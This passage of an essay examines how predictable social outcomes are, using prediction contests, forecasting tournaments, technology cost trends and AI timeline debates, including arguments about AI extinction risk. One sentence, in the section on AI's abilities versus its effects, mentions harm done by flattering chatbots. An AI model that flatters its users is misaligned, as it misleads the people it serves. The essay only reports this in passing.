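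The researchers assigned the visitors to groups at random. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest joined one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, and visitors could not see what happened in the other worlds. Any large difference between the worlds therefore had to come from chance and from people's reactions to one another.

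When people could see the download counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular songs less popular. The winners also varied more from world to world. Both effects were larger in a second round, when the page listed the songs in order of popularity. One song, "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, came first in one world and 40th in another.

A song's quality still affected its success. The researchers measured quality by downloads in the group that saw no counts, where "Lockdown" came 26th. The best songs by this measure rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere. An analyst could have forecast that each world would produce a few hits and many flops, and could have guessed fairly well how the best and worst songs would do, but couldn't have named the hits. The songs were free, though, so people may have followed the crowd more readily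 than they would when choosing a job or a house.

Watts later worked on a much larger test, reported in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016). The researchers tried to predict how many times people would share a tweet, using only information available before it was posted. They used 852 million tweets from February 2015, all with links to popular English-language websites. They judged their models by R², the fraction of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than predicting the average.

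Information about the content was almost useless for prediction, with R² below 0.05 even when the model included how widely people had shared the same link before. Basic facts about the author, such as the number of followers, raised R² to nearly 0.2, and adding the author's past success raised it to 0.42. On a smaller set of tweets with complete information, the best model reached 0.48. The author's past success alone predicted almost as well as all the other information combined.

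More than half of the variation may have remained unexplained because the researchers lacked the right data or model, or because the outcomes are partly random, in which case no amount of data would explain all of it. To see how large the random part could be, Martin and colleagues simulated 8 billion cascades (chains of sharing) on an artificial network of 7 million users. In the simulation, they could start the same post from the same user a thousand times and measure how much the results varied. That variation limits the R² that even a forecaster who knew everything about the starting conditions could achieve.

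With settings that roughly matched Twitter, the ceiling was 0.93 when all posts were equally contagious. It fell to 0.60 when their contagiousness varied by just 15 percent, probably because the more contagious posts spread very widely only some of the time. Small mistakes in estimating contagiousness also made predictions less accurate. In one set of simulations, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error rose from 20 to 30 percent.

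The 0.60 is close enough to the 0.48 to suggest that better data would not have helped much. But Martin and colleagues got the 0.60 from a simplified model of how posts spread, and did not measure the random part on Twitter itself. Their data on content covered the website, the subject and the link's record, but not whether a joke was funny or a piece of news was new. Some of what looks like luck may therefore have been quality they could not measure.

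How predictable the outcome seems also depends on the task researchers choose. In *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017) reanalysed the same tweets with one simple model. They found that one researcher could call its predictions "extremely accurate" by choosing a particular measure and a subset of the data, while another could report that 60 percent of the variation remained unexplained. Forecasts also improve greatly if the forecaster can watch the first stage of a cascade before predicting the rest. Such forecasts come too late to help anyone write a popular tweet, but they could help someone who wants to respond to one.

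The average size of Twitter cascades was much easier to predict than the size of a single cascade. Martin and colleagues report that an earlier model explained only about a third of the variation between individual cascades, but predicted average sizes almost perfectly (R² of about 0.98). Some other behaviour is predictable even for individuals. Hofman and colleagues cite a study of 50,000 mobile phone users in which people were, in any given hour, in their most usual location 70 percent of the time.

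### Riots and revolutions

In the music market, one person's download made another's slightly more likely. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter considered people who act only after a certain number of others have. He imagined 100 people in a square. One will riot even if nobody else does, the next will riot once one other person is rioting, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

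If someone who needs two other rioters takes the place of the person who needs one, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, and their average thresholds differ by only a hundredth of a person. Yet a newspaper would report a mass riot in one town and a lone vandal in the other, and readers might conclude that the towns had very different populations.

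The result is less fragile if several people share each threshold, but sudden jumps can still occur. Granovetter also considered crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve, with the average person waiting for 25 others to join. If the standard deviation is 12, the riot stops at about four people. If the standard deviation is 13, there are just enough people with low thresholds to keep the riot growing, and nearly everyone joins. A survey that measured the average threshold perfectly would not distinguish the two crowds, and few surveys could measure the spread accurately enough.

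Revolutions are even harder to forecast, because people under a dictatorship have good reason to hide their thresholds. The economist Timur Kuran made this argument in *Now Out of Never* (1991), an article about the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989. He called hiding one's real views "preference falsification". Each person compares the risk of protesting with the discomfort of pretending to support the government, and the risk falls as more people protest. Someone who privately hates the government may not know that her neighbours hate it too. A small event, such as a protest that the police fail to stop, can then prompt a few people to protest, and their example prompts others to join.

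Kuran cited a survey of East Germans from a few months after the Berlin Wall fell. When asked whether they had expected, a year earlier, such a peaceful revolution, 76 percent said it had taken them completely by surprise. They had lived in the country and knew its people's complaints at first hand, but they couldn't see one another's thresholds. Kuran also explained why revolutions tend to look inevitable afterwards. Once a government has fallen, its former supporters have a reason to claim they had always opposed it, so historians find plenty of evidence of discontent that no observer could have found beforehand.

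This theory is difficult to test because a quiet country might have many hidden opponents or very few. Someone could explain almost any outcome afterwards by assuming suitable thresholds. The theory is more useful as a warning that calm can conceal opposition. A forecaster who predicted every year that the East German government would survive would have been right for almost forty years and then wrong. On Kuran's account, the government lasted that long partly because its opponents hid their views, and it fell within weeks once enough of them stopped hiding them.

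## What has been forecast well, and what badly?

A single surprise, such as the fall of the East German government, is weak evidence of how predictable societies are. Researchers learn more by collecting many forecasts of the same kind and checking whether the forecasts were more accurate than a simple baseline. They have done this for individual lives, public attitudes, national borders and the cost of technologies. Forecasters have done worst with individual lives and best with technology costs, but this ranking is rough because the studies measure accuracy in different ways.

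### Individual lives

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest in which 160 teams of researchers tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship, and whether the family had been evicted. The data came from a study that had followed thousands of families since the birth of a child in a large American city around 2000. For each of 4,242 families, the teams had 12,942 pieces of information from the child's first nine years, including interviews with parents and teachers and tests of the child's vocabulary. The teams built their models using the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers used the other half to check the predictions.

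The best entries had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Predicting the average for everyone gives an R² of 0. A model with only four variables did slightly worse than the best entries and better than many others. Three of its variables described the mother at the child's birth, and the fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome. The teams used a wide range of methods but made similar predictions. Even the two most different entries had predictions closer to each other than the best entry's predictions were to the actual outcomes.

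For yes-or-no outcomes such as eviction, the R² comes from the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy for forecasts that state a probability. The Brier score of a single forecast is

(*f* − *x*)²,

where *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

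When an event is rare, a forecaster can get a low score without skill. About 6 percent of the families in the training data had suffered an eviction. Giving every family a 6 percent chance would produce an average score of about 0.056. The best model's R² of 0.05 means it lowered this to about 0.054. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* warns that such R² values are hard to compare when some outcomes are more common than others.

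To find out why even the best model predicted grades so poorly, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They split a model's expected squared error into two parts:

E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²].

*X* is everything in a child's record, *Y* is the child's actual grade average, and *f*(*X*) is the prediction. Var(*Y* | *X*) is the spread of grades among children with identical records. It is called irreducible error because no method can remove it using the same records. E[*Y* | *X*] is the true average grade of those children. The gap between that average and the prediction is learning error, which a better method or more cases could reduce.

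The interviews revealed some sources of irreducible error. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 for a boy the researchers call Charles, but he reported 1.75. That term he was attending his online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother ended the arrangement and his grades recovered. Another child, Bella, began to struggle after her father died unexpectedly. Both events happened after the model's data ended. Sometimes the survey had missed something that already mattered, such as the elderly neighbour who got a girl named Lola ready for school each morning.

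Recording more of these details would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error. Even if all 12,942 pieces of information were answers to yes-or-no questions, they could combine in 2¹²⁹⁴² ways, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. A model therefore has to predict a child's outcome from other children who resemble that child only loosely. The interviews can't show how much each kind of error contributed, and families can usually find an explanation for bad grades afterwards.

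A newer contest dealt with childbearing, which people partly plan. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports how 147 researchers used data that ended in 2020 to try to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some worked with a detailed survey of 1,382 people, and a smaller group also worked with government records on about 6 million.

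The best survey model identified 66 percent of the people who went on to have a child, and 91 percent of the people it predicted would have one did. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of these two percentages, was 0.76, and a perfect model would score 1. The best model using government records scored 0.59. Both scores were about three times those of a basic model that used facts such as age, education and whether someone had a partner. But a model that used only people's stated plans to have children scored 0.64 on the survey data, and most entries did not beat it.

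Births were more common in the survey, which makes a high F1 score easier to reach. But the survey model also did better when the organisers tested both models on the same people. Millions of records did not make up for having no data on people's own plans. Beyond about 100,000 people, adding records for more people barely improved the predictions.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated the highest score any model could reach. They simulated people for whom chance determined only how long conception took, whether a pregnancy lasted and whether contraception failed. A model given all other relevant information about these simulated people scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey version of the task. The real maximum is probably lower, since chance also affects who meets a partner or loses a job. Some of the gap between 0.76 and the simulated maximum is therefore probably also due to chance,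 but nobody knows how much.

### Why averages can be easier

An analyst who can't predict which residents will have a child may still predict roughly how many will. Hayek called forecasts of a system's general features "pattern predictions". His Nobel lecture gives the example of a ball game between players of similar skill. Someone who knew the state of every player's muscles and attention at each moment could probably predict the result, but nobody can collect those facts. A spectator who knows the rules can still predict the kinds of moves players will make.

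Averages are often predictable for a simpler reason: individual surprises partly cancel out. Suppose each of a million people independently has a 15 percent chance of having a child in the next three years. The expected number who do is 150,000, with a typical error (one standard deviation) of only about 360.

Hayek distrusted this kind of statistical reasoning about societies, because it treats people as if they were unconnected. The mathematics supports his worry. If the outcomes of any two people have a correlation of ρ, the typical error in the share who have a child is

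√( *p*(1 − *p*) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*] ),

where *p* is each person's chance and *n* is the number of people. With a correlation of just 0.01, the typical error rises from 360 people to about 36,000, and adding more people hardly reduces it. A recession or a change in child benefits could create such a correlation by affecting many people's plans at once.

Averaging also works poorly when one extreme case can outweigh the rest, as a world war outweighs dozens of border skirmishes. And it needs many largely separate cases. Researchers could predict the average size of Twitter cascades well because they averaged over a huge number of them, but a forecaster interested in one country's revolution has only one case.

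### Public attitudes over one year

The Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of social scientists, found national averages hard to forecast. Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues describe its two tournaments in *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*. In the first, 86 teams made 359 forecasts of American trends for each month from May 2020 to April 2021. They could choose among 12 trends, including life satisfaction, support for the two main parties, political polarisation, and racial and gender bias. The organisers gave them 39 months of past data.

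The statistical baselines were the historical average, a straight-line trend and a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds chance changes like those in the past. The organisers also collected forecasts from 802 members of the public, who saw the same data. On average, the social scientists did no better than the baselines or the public. They clearly beat all three baselines on only one of the 12 trends, how strongly people said they associated careers with men or women. In the second tournament, which began six months later, 120 teams beat all three baselines on five trends.

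Teams tended to do better if they were interdisciplinary, or if their members had published research on the trend in question or had taken part in forecasting contests before. About half the teams relied only on theory or intuition, and their forecasts were less accurate than those based on past data. Simple models beat complicated ones. But team characteristics and methods explained only about 4 percent of the variation in accuracy once Grossmann and colleagues allowed for some trends being harder to forecast than others. The teams' confidence in their forecasts was unrelated to their accuracy.

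The pandemic made this an unusual year, but the baselines were tested on the same year. The teams struggled partly because they had little data on how attitudes respond to a pandemic. Teams that entered both tournaments forecast the months from November 2020 to April 2021 twice, and their average error was about a fifth lower the second time, when they had six more months of data. Poor measurement probably wasn't the main problem, since party support was among the hardest trends to forecast even though its data were the most reliable.

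Errors in the first tournament were also larger for the first six months than for the last six. Many trends had moved sharply at the start of the pandemic and then begun to return towards their earlier levels, and the forecasters had underestimated this. A distant month can be easier to predict than a near one if a disturbance fades in between.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tests of longer forecasts are rare. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser looked for useful ones and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from the old records. Many forecasts were too vague to score. A 1964 forecast of "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" by 2000, for example, could mean a single universal vaccine or wide use of ordinary ones. Forecasters seldom stated how confident they were, often had little incentive to be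 accurate, and left researchers no baseline to compare their forecasts with.

A forecast can look better than it was if it isn't compared with a baseline. One of Muehlhauser's examples is a prediction from 1972 that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was only 3 percent too high. But the level in 1972 was about 327, so the forecaster overestimated the increase by nearly a quarter.

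The psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected a small set of forecasts that avoided most of these problems. The forecasts were made in 1988 and 1997, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* after the last came due in 2022. The forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that particular borders would change. Tetlock chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a better chance of success.

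The table gives average Brier scores. The "no change" baseline gives every event a zero chance.

| Horizon | Nuclear: no change | Nuclear: non-experts | Nuclear: experts | Borders: no change | Borders: non-experts | Borders: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 years | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 years | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

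Across all horizons, experts on the spread of nuclear weapons averaged 0.034, against 0.057 for non-experts. In their 25-year forecasts, the experts gave an average chance of 72 percent to changes that happened and 9 percent to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52 and 13 percent. Experts on borders had no such advantage, averaging 0.097 against 0.092 for non-experts, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups beat the baseline.

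Errors grew faster for borders (about 0.005 a year) than for nuclear weapons (about 0.002 a year). This may be because building a bomb takes years of work that specialists can partly observe, while borders can change suddenly when a government collapses. Kuran's account of revolutions suggests why such collapses are hard to predict.

The evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988, four of them nuclear experts, and 34 in 1997, including 11 nuclear experts and nine border experts. Only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, changed their nuclear status, so a forecaster who happened to worry about those three would look very skilled. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they asked easy questions about a fairly calm period. Even so, some of the forecasts show skill over 25 years, which should not happen if all long-range forecasting is hopeless.

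A calm period can also make forecasters who expect continuity look more accurate than they are. In 1997, nuclear experts gave, on average, a 5 percent chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. Non-experts said 13 percent. Nobody used one, so the experts got better scores. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores for both groups' 10- and 25-year forecasts as if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007. The experts would have done worse, averaging 0.85 to the non-experts' 0.73. Twenty-five years without a nuclear war therefore doesn't show which group estimated the risk better.

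### The cost of technologies

The cost of a technology often follows a fairly steady trend, but the trends differ greatly. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares three sources of electricity. Adjusted for inflation, coal costs about as much as it did in 1890. Power from new American nuclear plants became two or three times as expensive over several decades. Solar modules fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars.

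To find out how far ahead such trends can be trusted, they modelled the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ.

Here *y*ₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year *t*, μ is the average yearly change and *n*ₜ is a random shock. Each year starts from where the last one ended, so a shock has a lasting effect. An older approach assumed that costs fluctuate around a fixed trend line, which means shocks fade. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons. Most of their records were too short to test directly whether shocks last, but their results give little reason to think that costs reliably return to an old trend.

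The model also implies how quickly forecasts get worse. Suppose a forecaster estimates μ from *m* past yearly changes and uses it to predict the cost τ years ahead. If the shocks have a standard deviation of *K*, the expected squared error of the logarithm is

*K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*).

The τ term comes from the new shock each year brings. The τ²/*m* term comes from error in the estimated trend, which matters more the further the forecaster extends the trend. A longer record makes *m* larger and reduces this term.

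For example, suppose a technology's cost falls by about 10 percent a year, with shocks of about 10 percent (so μ is −0.1 and *K* is 0.1), and the forecaster has data on 20 past changes. A five-year forecast will typically be off by a factor of about 1.3, and a 20-year forecast by a factor of about 1.9. But over 20 years the trend cuts the cost to about a seventh of its starting level, so the forecaster can expect it to be between a quarter and a fourteenth of that level. That range is wide, but the forecast is still far better than predicting no change. For coal, which has no clear trend, predicting no change would do about as well as any other forecast.

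To test the method, Farmer and Lafond took cost records for 53 technologies, pretended to know only the costs up to some past date, and forecast the later ones. Once they adjusted for how far ahead each forecast was and the size of the shocks, the errors for different technologies followed much the same pattern. To get this fit, they had to make one change to the model to account for the fact that a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next, which makes long forecasts less accurate than the simple formula suggests. Some trends broke suddenly, but not often enough to ruin the forecasts overall.

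Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5 percent chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. By the mid-2020s, modules cost a fraction of the 2013 price. Experts have sometimes done much worse than simple trends. Farmer and Lafond cite a finding that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

Wright's law, another common method, ties the fall in cost to the total amount ever produced, as in the earlier example of solar panels. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares it with forecasts based on time alone. In most cases, the two methods' forecasts were off in the same direction and by similar amounts. Both probably fail when something unusual happens to the technology itself.

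The 53 technologies may have more regular cost trends than most, because people tend to keep long cost records for products that succeed. The method forecasts only cost, so an energy company can use it to predict that solar modules will probably get cheaper, but not whether local residents will let the company build a solar farm.

### Are AI's abilities easier to predict than its effects?

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly describe AI's technical progress as easier to forecast than its social effects.

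Measures of AI's abilities have risen fairly regularly. METR, a research organisation, measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and estimates the length of task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. In 2025 it estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but closer to every four months since 2024. Epoch AI, another research group, combines results from many tests into a single index, and also found faster progress from 2024 on. Someone who extended the older trend would have correctly predicted continued progress but underestimated its pace. Over two years, doubling every seven months multiplies the length by about 11, while doubling every four months multiplies it by 64.

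METR's tasks are mostly software problems, with clearer criteria for success than most jobs have. METR also has too few long tasks to test the newest systems properly, and it considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable. Any test becomes less informative once the best systems get nearly everything right. Progress also depends on investment, so the trend could break if investors lost confidence.

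Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of the difference between forecasting AI's abilities and forecasting its effects is a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, about the years up to 2026. They consider his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say those about its social impact did not even get the overall direction right, which he conceded in a conversation with one of them. They add that AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised when they wrote.

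One essay is weak evidence for a general rule, especially as Narayanan and Kapoor chose it knowing how its predictions had turned out. Predictions about society are also often vaguer, which makes them harder to judge fairly. But Narayanan and Kapoor's claim fits the better evidence on technology costs and public attitudes. It may need a qualification, and they partly supply it themselves, since they think users' habits change "slowly but predictably" while reforms of institutions are much harder to foresee. So a forecaster might find it easier to predict how many people will use a chatbot next year than whether schools will rewrite their exams because of it.

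### Could AI become a much better forecaster?

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and use simple software. They think such teams are already close to the irreducible error, which no forecaster could remove with the available data. A chess computer gains a great deal by calculating more moves, but they argue that forecasting offers much less to calculate, so a good team can extract almost everything useful from the data.

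Scott Alexander objects that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think people have reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they mean modern forecasters, who have training, polls and computers and may also use AI, rather than people relying on their biological abilities alone. They also accept that better data would lower the irreducible error.

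The Dutch birth contest gives their view some indirect support. One team fine-tuned a large language model on life histories written as text, and it scored 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 of a standard method based on decision trees. A lack of sophisticated computing did not seem to limit the forecasts. But predicting births from fixed records differs from predicting an election, where a forecaster can search for new information and decide what to trust.

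Tetlock's results suggest that AI could still gain an advantage through broad knowledge. Nuclear experts forecast better than equally educated people from other fields, so knowledge of a subject can matter. Few human teams can include a specialist on every country and weapons programme, but a single AI system might know much of what all those specialists know. Combined forecasts in Tetlock's study also beat most of the individuals who contributed to them, so individual forecasters have room to improve, even if the best teams are close to the limit of what can be predicted.

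Direct comparisons so far show AI catching up with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test in which AI systems and people forecast future events. In results from October 2025, the best language models did better than typical members of the public but had slightly worse Brier scores than superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. The gap had been shrinking, and the institute estimated that AI might close it around the end of 2026. Matching superforecasters would be compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. If AI systems then kept improving while well-equipped human teams did not, this would show the teams had been further from the limit than Narayanan and Kapoor believed.

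## Is unpredictability a reason to expect slow change?

A new technology could change a society quickly even if nobody can forecast its effects over several decades. People who infer slow change from unpredictability rarely spell out their reasoning. The closest published debate began with an essay by Tyler Cowen on whether AI might destroy humanity. It is about danger rather than speed, but much of its reasoning applies to both.

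### Cowen's agnosticism

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen wrote that nobody had any real idea at the start of the changes that printing or fossil fuels would bring. The printing press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Cowen thinks people can predict only the short-term effects of such technologies, and those imperfectly.

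Cowen concluded that the right response to predictions of catastrophe is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as fairly unlikely. He also thought that arguing about the distant future makes people gloomier than they should be. His reason was that destroying is easier than creating, so it is easier to describe how everything collapses than how a changed society holds together. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, about a podcast he recorded soon afterwards, Cowen (2023) quotes a summary of his position: people who fear that AI will destroy mankind need to make a more convincing case, and they are too willing to give the state more power to reduce an uncertain risk.

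Cowen's point is a good reason to doubt any one story of catastrophe. If a story has nine steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones do, the whole story has only about a 13 percent chance. But many different stories can have the same ending, so his point is a much weaker reason to think that the total chance of catastrophe is low. A doctor may think every detailed account of how a frail 95-year-old will die is unlikely, and still be confident that the patient will die within ten years.

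In the essay, Cowen expected AI to end a long period without radical technological change, "probably pretty soon". He also supported AI safety research and had helped fund some of it. He didn't claim there that change would be slow, and his later case for a slow take-off rests mainly on bottlenecks.

He made one exception to his agnosticism, predicting that AI's benefits would considerably outweigh its harms. He seems to have based this on earlier technologies such as printing and fire, which he thinks people would choose to have again. That is a reasonable kind of evidence, but anyone who uses it assumes that we can learn something about AI's long-term effects from the past.

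### Three attempts to rescue the inference

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander looked for a valid argument from "we can't predict anything" to "it'll be fine", and rejected three candidates. His running example is a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what the aliens wanted, and few people would find that uncertainty reassuring.

Counting the possible outcomes is not a reliable way to estimate a probability, because the outcomes may not be equally likely and the answer depends on how finely someone divides them. If there are a hundred outcomes and the aliens kill everyone in only one, counting puts the risk at 1 percent, even if that outcome is more likely than the others. Or suppose three people who know the same things about AI use counting to estimate the chance of fast change. Ann lists two outcomes, that AI transforms work within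 ten years and that it doesn't, and gets 50 percent. Ben splits the slow outcome into ten, according to the decade in which the change comes, and gets 9 percent. Carl splits the fast outcome into three, according to whether offices, factories or hospitals change first, and gets 75 percent.

Alexander's own rule has a similar flaw. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50 percent probability. Under that rule, AI has a 50 percent chance of transforming work within ten years and the same chance of doing so within twenty, which leaves no chance that the change comes in the second decade. Total ignorance therefore doesn't produce a usable forecast of either fast or slow change.

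Another candidate is to treat anything unproven as having no chance of happening. Alexander compares this to the start of the coronavirus pandemic, when doctors found no studies on whether the virus spread between people and told the public there was no evidence that it did, though they also had no evidence that it didn't. Similarly, nobody has proved either that AI will change societies within ten years or that it will take fifty. Alexander estimated the risk of extinction at 33 percent and complained that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean almost any number.

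The most promising candidate starts from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable cases. Disasters that kill all of humanity have never happened, so perhaps we should think them very unlikely until someone provides strong evidence. Alexander replied that the answer depends on which cases we compare. Of roughly a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But he also counted about a dozen occasions when a more intelligent species succeeded an earlier human ancestor, and he claimed that the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a risk near 100 percent. (This second record is weaker than it sounds, because some of those species may simply have evolved into their successors.)

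Knowing that the future is hard to predict doesn't help us judge how quickly AI will change the way people work. Someone who compares AI with electricity will expect the change to take decades, while someone who compares it with a software update may expect weeks. To choose between these comparisons, we need to know such things as whether firms must reorganise before AI is much use to them.

### Two forecasters

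A forecaster can express uncertainty by giving a range of dates. Suppose Ruth and Omar forecast how many years a new technology will take to transform the way most people work. Both think it is equally likely to take more or less than 30 years, so their forecasts have the same median. Ruth is fairly sure of her estimate, but Omar is much less sure of his.

Suppose also that both forecasts are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the number of years follows a bell curve. This is a convenient choice for waiting times, which can't be negative but can be very long. The chance that the change comes within *t* years is then

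Φ( ln(*t*/30) / σ ),

where σ measures the forecaster's uncertainty and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Ruth's σ is 0.5 and Omar's is 1.2.

| Time until the transformation | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 1.4% | 18% |
| 10 to 30 years | 48.6% | 32% |
| 30 to 90 years | 48.6% | 32% |
| Over 90 years | 1.4% | 18% |

Because Omar is less certain than Ruth about the timing, he gives about 13 times as much probability as she does both to a transformation within ten years and to a wait of more than 90 years. Like Ruth, anyone who is confident that the change will take decades needs to know more about the future than Omar does. If societies are very hard to predict, that is a reason to doubt such confidence.

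Greater uncertainty does lengthen the average wait, because a small chance of an extremely long wait pulls the average up. The average is 34 years in Ruth's forecast and 62 in Omar's. But Omar's average would mislead someone planning for the next decade, because the most likely time for the transformation in the same forecast is only about seven years away.

The example keeps the median fixed. Learning that a subject is hard to predict could reasonably lead a forecaster to change her median too, but it gives her no reason to move it later rather than earlier.

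Published forecasts about AI look more like Omar's than Ruth's. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses several in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting powerful AI soon, gave a 10 percent chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks within about a year, and a 10 percent chance that this would take more than 25 years. Ord's own forecast is for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were hostile to ours. His median is 2038, and his 80 percent range runs from 3 to 100 years. The top of that range is 33 times the bottom, compared with 22 times for Omar. These forecasts are mainly about what AI will be able to do, so they don't include all the time people would need to put it to use.

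Ord thinks much of the disagreement about dates comes from people describing different parts of similar forecasts. One person says AI could transform the world within a few years, another says it will more likely take ten or twenty, and both statements can be true.

Ord also warns officials against using uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive to justify assuming whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who is told that the volcano beside his town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he said the town should prepare both an evacuation plan, in case the volcano erupts soon, and earthworks to divert the lava, in case there is time to build them. Ord thinks human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away, partly because computing power and training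 data are limited and AI researchers may still need new ideas.

### Why "no change" is often a good bet

A better argument for expecting slow change is that in most years no technology transforms society, so someone who always predicts that next year will resemble this one is nearly always right. This is a sound default, but it depends on how rare transformations have been, not on how complex society is. In the same way, the owner of a reliable car expects it to start tomorrow because it nearly always has.

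The default also gets weaker over longer periods. If a transformation has a 1 percent chance of beginning in any given year, there is a 99 percent chance that none begins next year, but only about a 60 percent chance that none begins in the next fifty years.

Counting years may be the wrong way to measure how rare transformations are. The writer Freddie deBoer argued that we shouldn't expect to live through an especially important period, because one lifetime is such a small part of human history. A 100-year life covers about 0.03 percent of humanity's 300,000 years. In his reply, *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, Alexander accepts that figure as the chance that the biggest asteroid strike in human history happens in a given person's lifetime, since asteroids are equally likely to arrive in any century.

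Inventions are different, because they depend on people and on earlier inventions. About 7 percent of all the people who have ever lived are alive today. Alexander estimated that about 15 percent of economic and technological progress, measured in proportional terms, had happened during deBoer's lifetime. He then doubled this to get a 30 percent chance that one lifetime would include a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, because history has seen two such changes (the other was the start of farming).

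That number is very rough, because Alexander got the 15 percent partly by reading a graph by eye, and a period's share of past progress is not the same as the chance of a future transformation. Spread evenly over an 80-year life, 30 percent is only about 4 percent per decade. So even his figure supports expecting no transformation in any particular decade, though with much less confidence than deBoer has.

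Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, applied this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. He began with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After *n* failures in a row, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

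1/(*n* + 2).

Researchers had failed to build AGI in the 64 years from 1956 to 2020, so the rule gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the following year. The chance of success at some point in the next 16 years, up to the end of 2036, is

1 − (65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81) = 1 − 65/81,

or about 20 percent.

Davidson thought this was too high, because the rule also implies that researchers had a 50 percent chance of succeeding in their first year. When he assumed a first-year chance of 1 in 300 instead, based partly on the record of other ambitious technologies, the chance by 2036 fell to 4 percent. But it rose to 8 percent when he counted attempts by the amount of work researchers had done, and to 15 percent when he counted them by the computing power used. He expected both to grow quickly, so the next 16 years would contain far more attempts than a typical 16 years in the past.

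His calculation illustrates one way a base rate can stop applying. If people put much more effort into causing an event than they used to, how often it happened per year in the past is a poor guide to the future.

Direct evidence can also override a base rate. Alexander points out that about 0.05 percent of babies are born in Los Angeles, but anyone who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that figure. Davidson likewise meant his estimates as a starting point, to be revised based on how AI was progressing. Once a technology works and millions of people use it, the base rate from ordinary years matters less than what happened after comparable inventions.

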